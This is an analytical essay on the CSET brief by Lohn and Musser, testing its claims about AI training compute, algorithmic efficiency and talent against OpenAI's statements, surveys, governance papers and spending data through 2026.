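The brief's main evidence was a measurement of algorithmic efficiency, or how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that a 2018 network could match AlexNet's performance with one twenty-fifth of the compute needed in 2012. Over the same period, the compute used by the largest models grew 300,000-fold.

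Lohn and Musser concluded that better algorithms were unlikely to make up for a slowdown in compute, and the arithmetic supports them. A 25-fold gain in efficiency is 4.6 doublings, or one every 15 to 16 months, while a 300,000-fold rise in compute is 18 doublings. If a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal increase in compute, algorithms supplied about a fifth of the combined growth. If compute went from doubling every 3.4 months to every 7.5, efficiency would have to double every 4.4 months, three and a half times as fast as before, to keep the combined growth at its old rate.

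CSET also expected progress from specialised models such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed only a few weeks of training on 16 TPUs. At the $8 per TPU-hour implied by the brief's other figures, three weeks would cost about $65,000. Even at full speed, the TPUs would do only about 140 petaFLOPS-days of work in that time, or 4 percent of GPT-3's training compute. AlphaFold is good evidence that a major scientific result doesn't need record-breaking compute. But the 2017 transformer paper also needed very little compute, and it appeared when compute was growing fastest, so AlphaFold is weak evidence that the field was changing direction.

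The biggest gap in the reasoning is between "compute will grow more slowly" and "progress will depend mostly on other things". Compute on the trend line grew so fast that it could slow dramatically and still outpace the alternatives:

| Source of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute, doubling every 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Compute, doubling every 7.5 months | 3.0-fold |
| Compute, doubling every 10.7 months | 2.2-fold |
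| Algorithmic efficiency at AlexNet's level, 2012–2018 | 1.7-fold |
| Computation per dollar, doubling every two years | 1.4-fold |

At the rates the largest models were actually achieving, algorithms would supply between a third and two fifths of the combined growth. That share is bigger than before, which is a reason to pay more attention to algorithms. But algorithms would overtake compute only if compute took more than about 15 months to double. Lohn and Musser gave no reason to expect such a severe slowdown and wrote that the trend would probably "slow rather than end abruptly".

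### Cheaper training and cheaper answers

Algorithmic efficiency has since improved faster than the AlexNet comparison suggested. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing models by a factor of about three each year. Compute for leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, so algorithms would supply about two fifths of the combined growth, twice their share between 2012 and 2018. The comparison is rough because the older figure is for image recognition, but it fits Lohn and Musser's expectation that algorithms would matter more, although compute was still growing quickly.

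A much larger figure measures something else. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. (That is a 750-fold fall, far steeper than the average, which would give about 47-fold over 18 months.)

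The cost of running a finished model can fall while training gets more expensive. For example, a developer who halves a model's size and trains it on four times as much text doubles the training compute, but if the smaller model performs as well, each answer costs about half as much. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, and the price of the small model's answers need not reflect what the large one cost to train.

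*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and traces this to better hardware and economic forces such as competition, as well as better algorithms. The threefold figure is the relevant one for an argument about the cost of training runs. This fall in running costs matters more for who can use AI, which was also one of Lohn and Musser's concerns.

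### The three recommendations

Lohn and Musser first advised the US government to develop and attract talent. They recommended more investment in AI and computer science education, more H-1B visas (work visas for skilled foreigners) for AI researchers, and broader efforts to attract immigrants generally. They argued that improving algorithms and coordinating thousands of processors take far more expertise than buying the processors.

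The brief's second recommendation concerned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed public service that would give researchers computing power, data and support. The brief said NAIRR should expand access to computing, especially for students and academics, but could probably never match the major research centres. It therefore recommended that NAIRR also teach people to write more efficient algorithms and to train models across many machines. It suggested bringing machine learning researchers together with specialists in distributed systems and programming languages.

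This advice gets stronger if compute keeps growing. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) puts the proposed funding for the NAIRR at $2.25 billion. By 2026, the AI industry was investing roughly that much in chips and datacentres every day. A public research service cannot compete at that scale, but it can still train people.

Finally, Lohn and Musser wanted policymakers to encourage the owners of large models to let vetted researchers use them. They feared that a few organisations with huge compute budgets would control the models that everybody else's research depended on. This could create oligopolies and shrink the pool of talent by leaving other researchers with fewer opportunities. They acknowledged that restricting access can also keep dangerous models away from malicious users, and offered no general rule for weighing wider access against the risk of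 misuse.

CNAS shared part of this worry in 2024. It thought rising costs might produce an oligopoly at the frontier, but that older capabilities would spread rapidly as they became cheaper to reproduce. By the end of 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI. A researcher with a small budget can therefore study roughly last year's capabilities at home, but needs the owners' permission to study the newest ones.

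### What AI researchers said they lacked

In June 2022, five months after the brief came out, CSET sent a survey to AI researchers in the United States about what limited their work. Lohn and Musser wrote the resulting report, *"The Main Resource Is the Human"* (2023), with three others. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* confirms that Gelles and colleagues analysed the same responses for AAAI, a major AI conference, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

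For its survey, CSET compiled a list of 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. It added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. 410 people completed the survey and 123 answered part of it. If CSET wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than 2 percent responded. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government.

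Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project. Only 52 percent said this of large amounts of compute, and 51 percent of unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

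CSET also asked respondents what drives progress in the field as a whole. The table shows the share who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress over the past decade, or would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
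| More compute | 59% | 40% |

Respondents rated each factor separately and could strongly agree with several, which is why the first column adds up to 202 percent. *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, wrongly presents the 59 and 40 percent as the shares who considered compute the main driver.

The survey answers support Lohn and Musser's expectation about algorithms better than their emphasis on talent. Even for the next decade, fewer people strongly agreed that more researchers would be important than said the same of more compute. Researchers may also overrate the importance of researchers out of self-interest, a risk that CSET itself warned of, according to Gilbert + Tobin. When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grants, 268 chose compute and only 148 chose technical staff.

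People who already used a lot of compute were an exception to the general pattern. They worried more about having enough in future, and academics at the top of the range worried most. There were so few of them that Gelles and colleagues merged the two highest categories into one for everything above 50,000 GPU-hours. For comparison, Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The survey is therefore informative about ordinary AI researchers, but Lohn and Musser's forecast concerned the few teams that train the largest models. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged this difference, writing that compute was holding back progress towards more general models but that the constraint affected only a small minority of researchers.

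In a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Musser used the same difference to argue that policymakers were paying too much attention to the frontier. About three quarters of the 25 newest models in a widely used database were language models, but a far smaller share of AI researchers worked mainly on language. Musser wanted policymakers to spend public money on neglected subjects such as AI safety, which often needs less compute, instead of copying what industry was already doing.

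That is a reasonable case for how to spend a research budget, but it doesn't show that talent can replace compute at the frontier. When CSET advertised a talk by Musser in May 2023, *How important is compute to the future of AI?*, it nevertheless cited both the slowdown and the survey as evidence that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever" policymakers wanted.

### Compute as a means of control

Governments may also want to restrain AI, and compute has advantages over talent for that purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case in detail. Large computing clusters are hard to hide, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. And a single company makes most of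 the world's advanced AI chips, so there are few places to monitor.

Talent is much harder to measure, and Sastry and colleagues think privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far governments can control it. The exceptions they mention include education funding and visa decisions, the same tools Lohn and Musser recommended. The two papers are compatible on this point because Lohn and Musser asked how to speed up AI progress, while Sastry and colleagues mainly ask how governments could monitor, direct and limit it. Sastry and colleagues also cite CSET's survey report to support the point that extra compute is of little use without people who can use it well.

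The brief and Sastry and colleagues differ more about the future. The brief argued that the growth of training compute could not last, while Sastry and colleagues describe it as doubling about every six months and expect the most capable models to keep needing more. Any fixed level of capability costs less to reach each year, so controls on compute gradually stop working for older capabilities. They keep working for the newest models as long as larger training runs produce better ones. If the returns from larger runs diminished, more developers could catch up with the leaders and controls on chips would achieve less.

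Lohn and Musser saw AlphaFold as an encouraging sign that progress could require little compute. Sastry and colleagues use it to illustrate a loophole, because a dangerous specialised model might also need too little compute for regulators to notice. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 need. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It allowed for this problem by lowering the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

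The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute with oil and steel. It opposes the view that compute is just one input among many, about as important as talent or data. CSET had concluded something close to this view from its survey.

### Who used the brief

US policy focused more on compute in the year after the CSET brief, although Lohn and Musser had asked for a different emphasis. In October 2022, the government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2023, the task force planning the NAIRR proposed to reserve its largest expenditures "for large computing investments", as Musser complained in The Hill.

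There is little evidence that the brief influenced officials or the press. No major law or government report appears to be based on it. Its clearest use was in forecasting, where Epoch AI's researchers cited it as a reason to expect slower growth in spending. Sastry and colleagues also cite it. CSET notes that a Politico newsletter mentioned its compute research, but the newsletter was citing the 2023 survey. Even Gelles and colleagues, whose co-authors included Musser, do not cite the brief, and they use OpenAI's original post as their source for the 3.4-month doubling.

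## How OpenAI and outside analysts described the same limits

In the 2018 post that introduced the 3.4-month doubling, OpenAI's Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost, the obstacle Lohn and Musser put first, would eventually limit how many chips developers could use at once, and that physics would limit each chip's efficiency. They still thought the trend could continue for several more years. Lohn and Musser started from the same trend and obstacle but concluded that the growth could not last.

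### What OpenAI expected in 2018

Amodei and Hernandez gave several reasons why the growth might last. Startups were designing chips for AI, and researchers could combine the new ways of spreading work over many processors. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing for inference, which took many more chips than training. If a large training run became valuable enough, they could move some of those chips to training or afford to buy a similarly large set.

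Amodei and Hernandez wrote that "absolute limits remain far away", because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, while the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions. They concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

That is a weaker claim than a prediction that the trend will continue, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who is sure the trend will stop. Lohn and Musser instead put the burden on anyone who expected the trend to continue. They argued that this meant believing somebody would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson.

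In a 2019 addendum, which extended the data back to 1959, OpenAI called the future of compute very uncertain but said it was difficult to be confident that the rapid increase would stop. This went further than its original post, which had limited the claim to the short term. OpenAI was wrong if it meant a doubling every 3.4 months, because nothing can grow elevenfold a year for long, but right if it meant only that compute would keep rising quickly. Much of the apparent disagreement with the CSET brief comes from this ambiguity.

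### A trillion dollars or the US economy

The two yardsticks look very different. OpenAI compared one training run with the whole world's hardware spending, and Lohn and Musser compared it with famous science projects and then with US GDP. But it is easy to work out how long the trend would take to reach OpenAI's limit. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018, the number of doublings to $1 trillion is

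log₂($1 trillion ÷ $5 million) ≈ 17.6,

and at 3.4 months each, those take five years. A model on the trend would have needed the world's entire hardware budget by the middle of 2023. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, that would add about ten months.

At the CSET brief's prices, the trend line reaches $1 trillion in early 2025, about 16 months before it reaches US GDP, so choosing one limit over the other hardly affects when the trend becomes impossible. The $1 trillion date is later than 2023 partly because OpenAI counted the purchase price of the hardware, while Lohn and Musser counted only the rent for one run. The two sides gave different impressions because they expressed the distance to the limit differently, and a factor of 200,000 sounds like much more room than five years.

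The time horizon matters more. OpenAI's "several more years", written in May 2018, might mean until 2021 or 2023. Lohn and Musser wrote in January 2022 that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. Both statements could have been true if the doubling had continued until 2022 and then stopped.

Amodei and Hernandez argued that even a reasonable chance of much more capable systems made it urgent to start work on safety and malicious use. Lohn and Musser were advising governments on how to divide a research budget, which depends on the most likely outcome. It can be sensible to prepare for much more capable systems while budgeting on the assumption that they won't arrive.

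The two analyses differ on the limits of using many processors at once. Amodei and Hernandez thought that recent methods had greatly raised the limit, at least for some applications, and gave AlphaGo Zero as the most visible example. Lohn and Musser thought traffic between processors was arguably the main impediment to larger models. The difference may be partly due to a change in the largest systems. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself, and separate machines can play separate games with little communication. By 2021 the largest systems were language models, which are harder to divide among machines.

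### Brockman's five-year forecast

Six weeks after OpenAI published the post, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, presented continued growth as a forecast rather than a possibility. He told two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that compute had been doubling every three and a half months and that OpenAI expected this "to continue for the next five years", according to the official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He said this would require only proven hardware technologies, not a breakthrough such as quantum computing.

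Brockman compared the growth to a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years, and five years later 100 million years. The first step is the 300,000-fold rise since 2012. The second is a 125,000-fold rise, or 17 doublings in 60 months, which is again one every three and a half months. Brockman therefore almost certainly meant that growth would continue at the same rate.

Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is more careful. He wrote that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but gave no date. In a separate sentence, he wrote that existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years.

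The spoken forecast covered the period up to June 2023. The largest model by then was GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days of training compute. How well the forecast did depends on whether growth is measured from AlphaGo Zero, the largest system when the forecast was made, or from the trend line, which was well below it.

| Starting point | June 2018 (petaFLOPS-days) | Forecast for June 2023 | Forecast ÷ GPT-4 |
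|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 1,860 | 270 million | about 1,200 |
| OpenAI's trend line | about 180 | 27 million | about 115 |

Either way, the forecast was far too high. The record for training compute rose about 124-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, which is seven doublings instead of the 17 forecast. Most of that rise came after the stall Lyzhov described. The weaker written claim was much more accurate, because existing hardware did allow large increases.

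Brockman defended the forecast on technical grounds, saying in the written statement that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups and that researchers were learning to train on many computers at once. The statement doesn't estimate the cost of the training runs, although OpenAI had just named cost as a limit in its own post. At the CSET brief's price of $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the two forecasts in the table imply costs of about $120 billion and $12 billion for a single run. Carey pointed out this problem within two weeks of the hearing.

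Brockman was less certain about what the computing would achieve. Asked why OpenAI disagreed with the Government Accountability Office, which thought human-level AI was probably decades away, Brockman said the growth didn't mean such AI would come soon, only that nobody could rule it out. Brockman repeated the battery comparison at a conference in 2019 and said that compute had grown tenfold every year since 2012, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI explainability and reasoning should inform future AI models*. At that point, the record for training compute had hardly moved for well over a year.

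### Garfinkel's opposite conclusion

Brockman saw fast growth in compute as a reason to take human-level AI seriously sooner. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued that the same data could just as easily support the opposite view. The argument starts from OpenAI's premise that compute was one of the main drivers of progress, and draws two conclusions from the discovery that compute had been growing faster than people thought.

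The first is that compute had achieved less than people thought. AI's improvement since 2012 was already visible, and OpenAI's analysis changed only the estimate of how much compute it had taken. Someone who assumed that compute had grown at the pace of Moore's law would have expected a sevenfold rise, or 2.8 doublings. It actually rose 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, so each doubling had produced less than a sixth of the progress that this person would have credited to it.

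The second is that such fast growth could not last as long, for the reasons Carey gave. Together, they imply that progress should slow fairly soon, and that AI will then be less advanced than people had hoped.

Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people usually interpret such data this way in other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, observers worry about the future of drug research. Garfinkel thought anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed to explain why.

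Garfinkel considered one possible explanation, that AI might become far more useful once it passes some threshold, such as the computing power of the human brain. Faster growth would then bring the threshold closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. But one would have to estimate the threshold, show that compute would reach it before the growth ended, and show that this much compute would be nearly sufficient by itself to make AI far more useful. Garfinkel doubted that anybody could do all three convincingly.

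The prediction that compute growth would slow was correct, and the slowdown had probably begun before Garfinkel wrote, but the prediction about progress was much less accurate. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large advances, even though they used far less compute than they would have if the trend had continued, partly because algorithms had improved.

The return on compute also depends on what one measures. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes how a language model's general ability to predict text improves smoothly as it grows, while particular skills can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The figure was 8 percent with 13 billion parameters and 80 percent with 175 billion. Anyone judging by the smaller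 models would have badly underestimated what the largest could do. This is close to the threshold effect that Garfinkel was sceptical about, but it applies to one skill at a time rather than to intelligence as a whole.

### How later papers from the laboratories treated cost

OpenAI's own researchers had published figures that support much of the CSET argument. Hernandez and Brown (2020) attributed the growth in compute partly to better hardware, which they assumed had followed Moore's law, and partly to greater spending and the use of more chips in parallel. Their paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, was also the source of the 25-fold efficiency gain that Lohn and Musser used.

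OpenAI attributed a sevenfold gain to Moore's law. That leaves a gain of roughly 43,000-fold (300,000 ÷ 7), or about 15 of the 18 doublings, from the part of the growth that OpenAI expected cost to limit.

Hernandez and Brown also reported that total investment in AI, through startups, public offerings and mergers, rose from about $12 billion in 2012 to $63 billion in 2018, a fivefold increase. Spending on the largest training run grew by a factor of tens of thousands. It could grow so much faster than the industry's funding only because it had started so small. Lohn and Musser later made the same point about GDP, but Hernandez and Brown did not draw this conclusion. They wrote that a credible forecast would be a substantial undertaking, and declined to say whether any of the trends would continue.

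They were more interested in how quickly old results get cheaper. In a public competition to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year through better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing and better use of each chip. This does not contradict the CSET brief, because the cost of setting a new record can rise sharply even as old results become much cheaper to repeat.

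Ganguli and colleagues published their paper in February 2022, a month after the CSET brief. Its authors include Amodei and Hernandez, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic. A footnote cites Lohn and Musser for the view that the trend might not be sustainable, without elaborating.

The main text describes cost as a barrier for universities and, for companies, a risk that scaling laws reduce. Scaling laws are equations that predict how much a model will improve with more compute, data and parameters, so a company can calculate in advance what a larger model will cost and roughly how good it will be. If the model's general performance is closely tied to something customers pay for, the company can also estimate the return.

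A company that can predict its returns has less reason to hold back from investing, which strengthens the objection that AI, unlike big science, can pay for itself. But Ganguli and colleagues only describe why companies would invest, and don't show that the returns would keep pace with costs that grow elevenfold a year.

They also compare AI with big science, but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that large models were cheap by the standards of academic science, and that governments could afford to build the computers for much larger ones. The Large Hadron Collider, which found the Higgs boson, cost $5 billion to build, whereas training a leading model cost $1 million to $10 million. The collider cost 500 times as much as a $10 million model. On the trend line, training costs would grow 500-fold in two and a half years, but at the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues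 later measured, this would take seven years.

### Public money and institutional motives

The requests that OpenAI and CSET made to government don't fit very well with the idea of a dispute between a company that wanted more computing and a think tank that wanted more researchers.

In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, a month before OpenAI's post, Clark (2018) asked a House subcommittee on OpenAI's behalf to fund more PhD places in AI and ensure that foreign students could take them. His request was nearly the same as the CSET brief's first recommendation. The University of California, Berkeley, had admitted 13 of 474 applicants for AI doctorates in 2011 and 46 of 2,229 in 2018. At the hearing that included the five-year forecast, Brockman said that staying ahead in AI was "really about the talent".

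In its 2019 addendum, OpenAI asked policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, because some of it was becoming too expensive. OpenAI had also suggested dedicated computing clusters where universities and companies could test the safety of AI systems together. Ganguli and colleagues also wanted subsidised computing for academics, and said universities would need money to hire and keep technical staff. Lohn and Musser wanted wider access to computing too, but put less emphasis on it and warned against treating it as the main way to help researchers.

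The people involved also knew each other's work. Hernandez, who co-wrote OpenAI's original post, discussed Carey's analysis with Carey and commented on a draft of Garfinkel's. Lohn and Musser thanked Girish Sastry, then at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, then at Anthropic, for feedback. Lohn and Sastry were also among the dozens of co-authors of a 2020 report on how AI developers could back up their claims about safety. Ganguli and colleagues thanked Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy and a member of OpenAI's board.

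The acknowledgements make it unlikely that either side was unaware of the other's arguments. They don't show that the reviewers agreed with what they read, only that they gave comments, and Lohn and Musser don't say what the comments were.

Both organisations had something to gain from their conclusions. OpenAI's post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there, and a laboratory that trains large models benefits if people expect large models to matter. CSET had already published work on each of its talent recommendations, so a slowdown in compute made its existing advice more relevant. These interests might have influenced what each emphasised, but the texts can't show whether they did. OpenAI also published a list of important results that needed very little compute, and it paid for the efficiency research that Lohn and Musser relied on, which a company that only wanted to promote spending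 on chips would be unlikely to do.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI has since described one of the CSET brief's limits, saying in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that there won't be enough compute in the world to meet demand. Lohn and Musser had treated scarce chips as a reason to look for progress elsewhere, but Brockman suggested that if the leading laboratories' models keep improving at a similar pace, the laboratory with the most compute will win.

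## Training compute and spending since 2022

If training compute had followed the trend line, it would have doubled 17.4 times between the end of 2021 and December 2026, from just over a million petaFLOPS-days to about 1.8 × 10^11 petaFLOPS-days (1.5 × 10^31 FLOP) for one model. At the CSET brief's price of $450 per petaFLOPS-day, that model would cost about $80 trillion, roughly two and a half times US GDP.

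The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models have probably used more, but leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and Epoch AI says it has little data on their models after early 2025.

The size of their computer fleets gives some idea of what they could have done. Anthropic had the use of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If it had put a quarter of them to work on one model for three months, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, the run would have come to

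300,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP,

or about four times Grok 4. The last two rows of the table make far more generous assumptions.

| Training run | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Trend line (FLOP) | Trend line ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^27 | about 80 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^29 | about 1,000 |
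| Largest datacentre, running for nine months | December 2026 | 2.8 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^31 | about 500 |
| All the world's AI chips, running for a year | December 2026 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^31 | about 12 |

The largest datacentre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The figure for the whole world assumes 50 million, three times the number operating at the end of 2025. Training a model with the compute the trend predicts would take about twelve years, even using all 50 million. The 3.4-month doubling has therefore certainly ended, regardless of what developers have left unpublished.

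### Growth sped up after the brief

Lohn and Musser also expected the growth of compute to slow. Compute then grew more slowly than the trend line implied, but faster than developers had actually been increasing it before.

AlphaGo Zero set a training compute record of about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. By early 2022 the record was around 10^24, which is growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Over the next three and a half years, up to Grok 4, the record rose 500-fold, or almost sixfold a year. The start date inflates the second growth rate, because GPT-4 came soon afterwards and was a big jump. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record grew fourfold a year.

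Epoch AI fits a line through the five most compute-intensive language models at each date, a method that depends less on single systems. It estimates that compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold growth a year. Sevilla and colleagues had found doubling times of 7.5 to 10.7 months for the largest models up to early 2022. The samples differ, but the difference in growth is in the same direction as the one in the records.

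The trend line reached 10^26 FLOP in January 2022, the month CSET published the brief. According to Epoch AI, the first model to exceed that level was xAI's Grok 3, about three years later, in February 2025.

Part of the growth in compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI reports that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This can't go on much longer, because once a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach that length around 2027. If developers didn't make up for it with more chips, fivefold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4).

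Most of the evidence for the period since early 2025 is indirect. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, which is consistent with training runs growing four- or fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of a little over threefold a year.

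### What counts as a training run

When Lohn and Musser wrote, training a large language model mostly meant pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Generating these attempts takes a lot of computing, of the same kind used to answer customers' questions.

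*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, estimates that the big models of late 2025, probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and that their reinforcement learning used about as much compute as their pre-training. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, counting only pre-training would miss about half the total. That omission equals one doubling, or about five months of growth, which matters when comparing two models but hardly affects the comparison with the trend line.

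Inference is a bigger complication, because a count of training compute would miss much of the recent improvement in models. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so some of their ability depends on computing done when they are used. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way.

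Training the final version of a model also uses a fairly small part of a developer's compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, at least, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. In a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explained that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run.

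### Lohn's second look in 2023

Lohn (2023) returned to the question in *Scaling AI*, almost two years after the brief, with better data from Epoch AI's database. He kept only models with at least 10 percent as much compute as the previous record holder. He then compared two descriptions of their growth, a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a line with a kink where growth slows.

A kinked line will always fit at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Lohn therefore used two standard tests that penalise extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion put the chance that the straight line was the better description at one in fifty million. The Bayesian information criterion favoured the kinked line by 32, where a difference of 5 to 10 already counts as strong evidence.

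The result is strong evidence against a single straight line. It is weaker evidence about why the line bends, because Lohn compared only two shapes. Sevilla and colleagues had proposed a third, with a jump in compute in late 2015 and slower growth among the largest models afterward. Much of that slower growth may be due to the two AlphaGo systems of 2017, which would also pass Lohn's 10 percent filter. The data also end in November 2023, so the bend doesn't show whether growth will later speed up or slow down.

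Lohn had other reasons to expect slower growth. The time between OpenAI's successive GPT models had doubled at each step, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and OpenAI said in mid-2023 that it was not yet training GPT-5. Lohn also dropped the equations behind the brief's error about GPT-4's size. Those equations implied that a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $25 million to train. The Chinchilla rule raised that to about $650 million, though the model would be much more capable.

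A larger model is also more expensive to use. Lohn calculated that inference costs grow with the square root of training costs, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs ten times as much to run. At GPT-4's reported $100 million, the formula gives $0.24 per thousand tokens, twice what OpenAI was charging. He took this as a reason for companies to prefer smaller models. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the smallest version of Meta's LLaMa was attracting 25 times as many downloads as the 65-billion-parameter version. (As Lohn pointed out, people who need the most capable models may not use Hugging Face at all, because the best ones weren't there.)

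### Diminishing returns on a coding test

Lohn based his main economic argument on a programming benchmark. OpenAI had shown that performance on 23 of the benchmark's problems improved predictably with training compute. Lohn converted the compute into dollars, assuming GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and converted the performance into the chance that a program works.

| Training cost | Programs that work | Chance that ten in a row work |
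|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 1% |
| $100 million | 74% | 5% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 11% |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 39% |

Each further tenfold increase in spending produces a smaller improvement in the middle column. At the time, the record on the full benchmark was 94.4 percent, set by a system that used GPT-4 more cleverly. Lohn estimated that reaching that score with a bigger model alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

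The last column, which isn't Lohn's, assumes that a project needs ten programs and that each works or fails independently. Measured this way, the step from $100 million to $1 billion is worth more than the one before it. A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so its gains must shrink eventually, but the value of a system that completes long tasks may grow quickly over the same range. Lohn recognised this possibility, writing that small improvements might "unlock" valuable or dangerous abilities. He treated it as a question for further research and concluded from the evidence he had that companies appeared "more reluctant" to increase their spending.

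That conclusion did not hold up. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* charts what the large cloud companies spent on buildings and equipment:

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion |
| 2021 | $131 billion |
| 2022 | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion |

Lohn wrote in 2022, the only year in the series when spending fell. Spending then rose fivefold in three years. AI developers increased their spending even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

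Lohn was more accurate about the models themselves. If the forum estimate of late-2025 models is correct, developers mostly held back from making models much larger than GPT-4 for more than two years after its release. They spent the extra money on experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Companies still bought computers readily, despite their reluctance to put everything into one enormous pre-training run.

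### One run, one company, one industry

The cost of a training run, a company's compute bill and the industry's capital spending measure different things and differ by factors of ten to several hundred, but people often quote them interchangeably.

No developer has published the cost of the largest training run of 2026, so it has to be estimated. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million. Costs have since grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates one uses. Over three and three-quarter years, that growth would bring the cost of the largest run to between about $1 billion and $4 billion.

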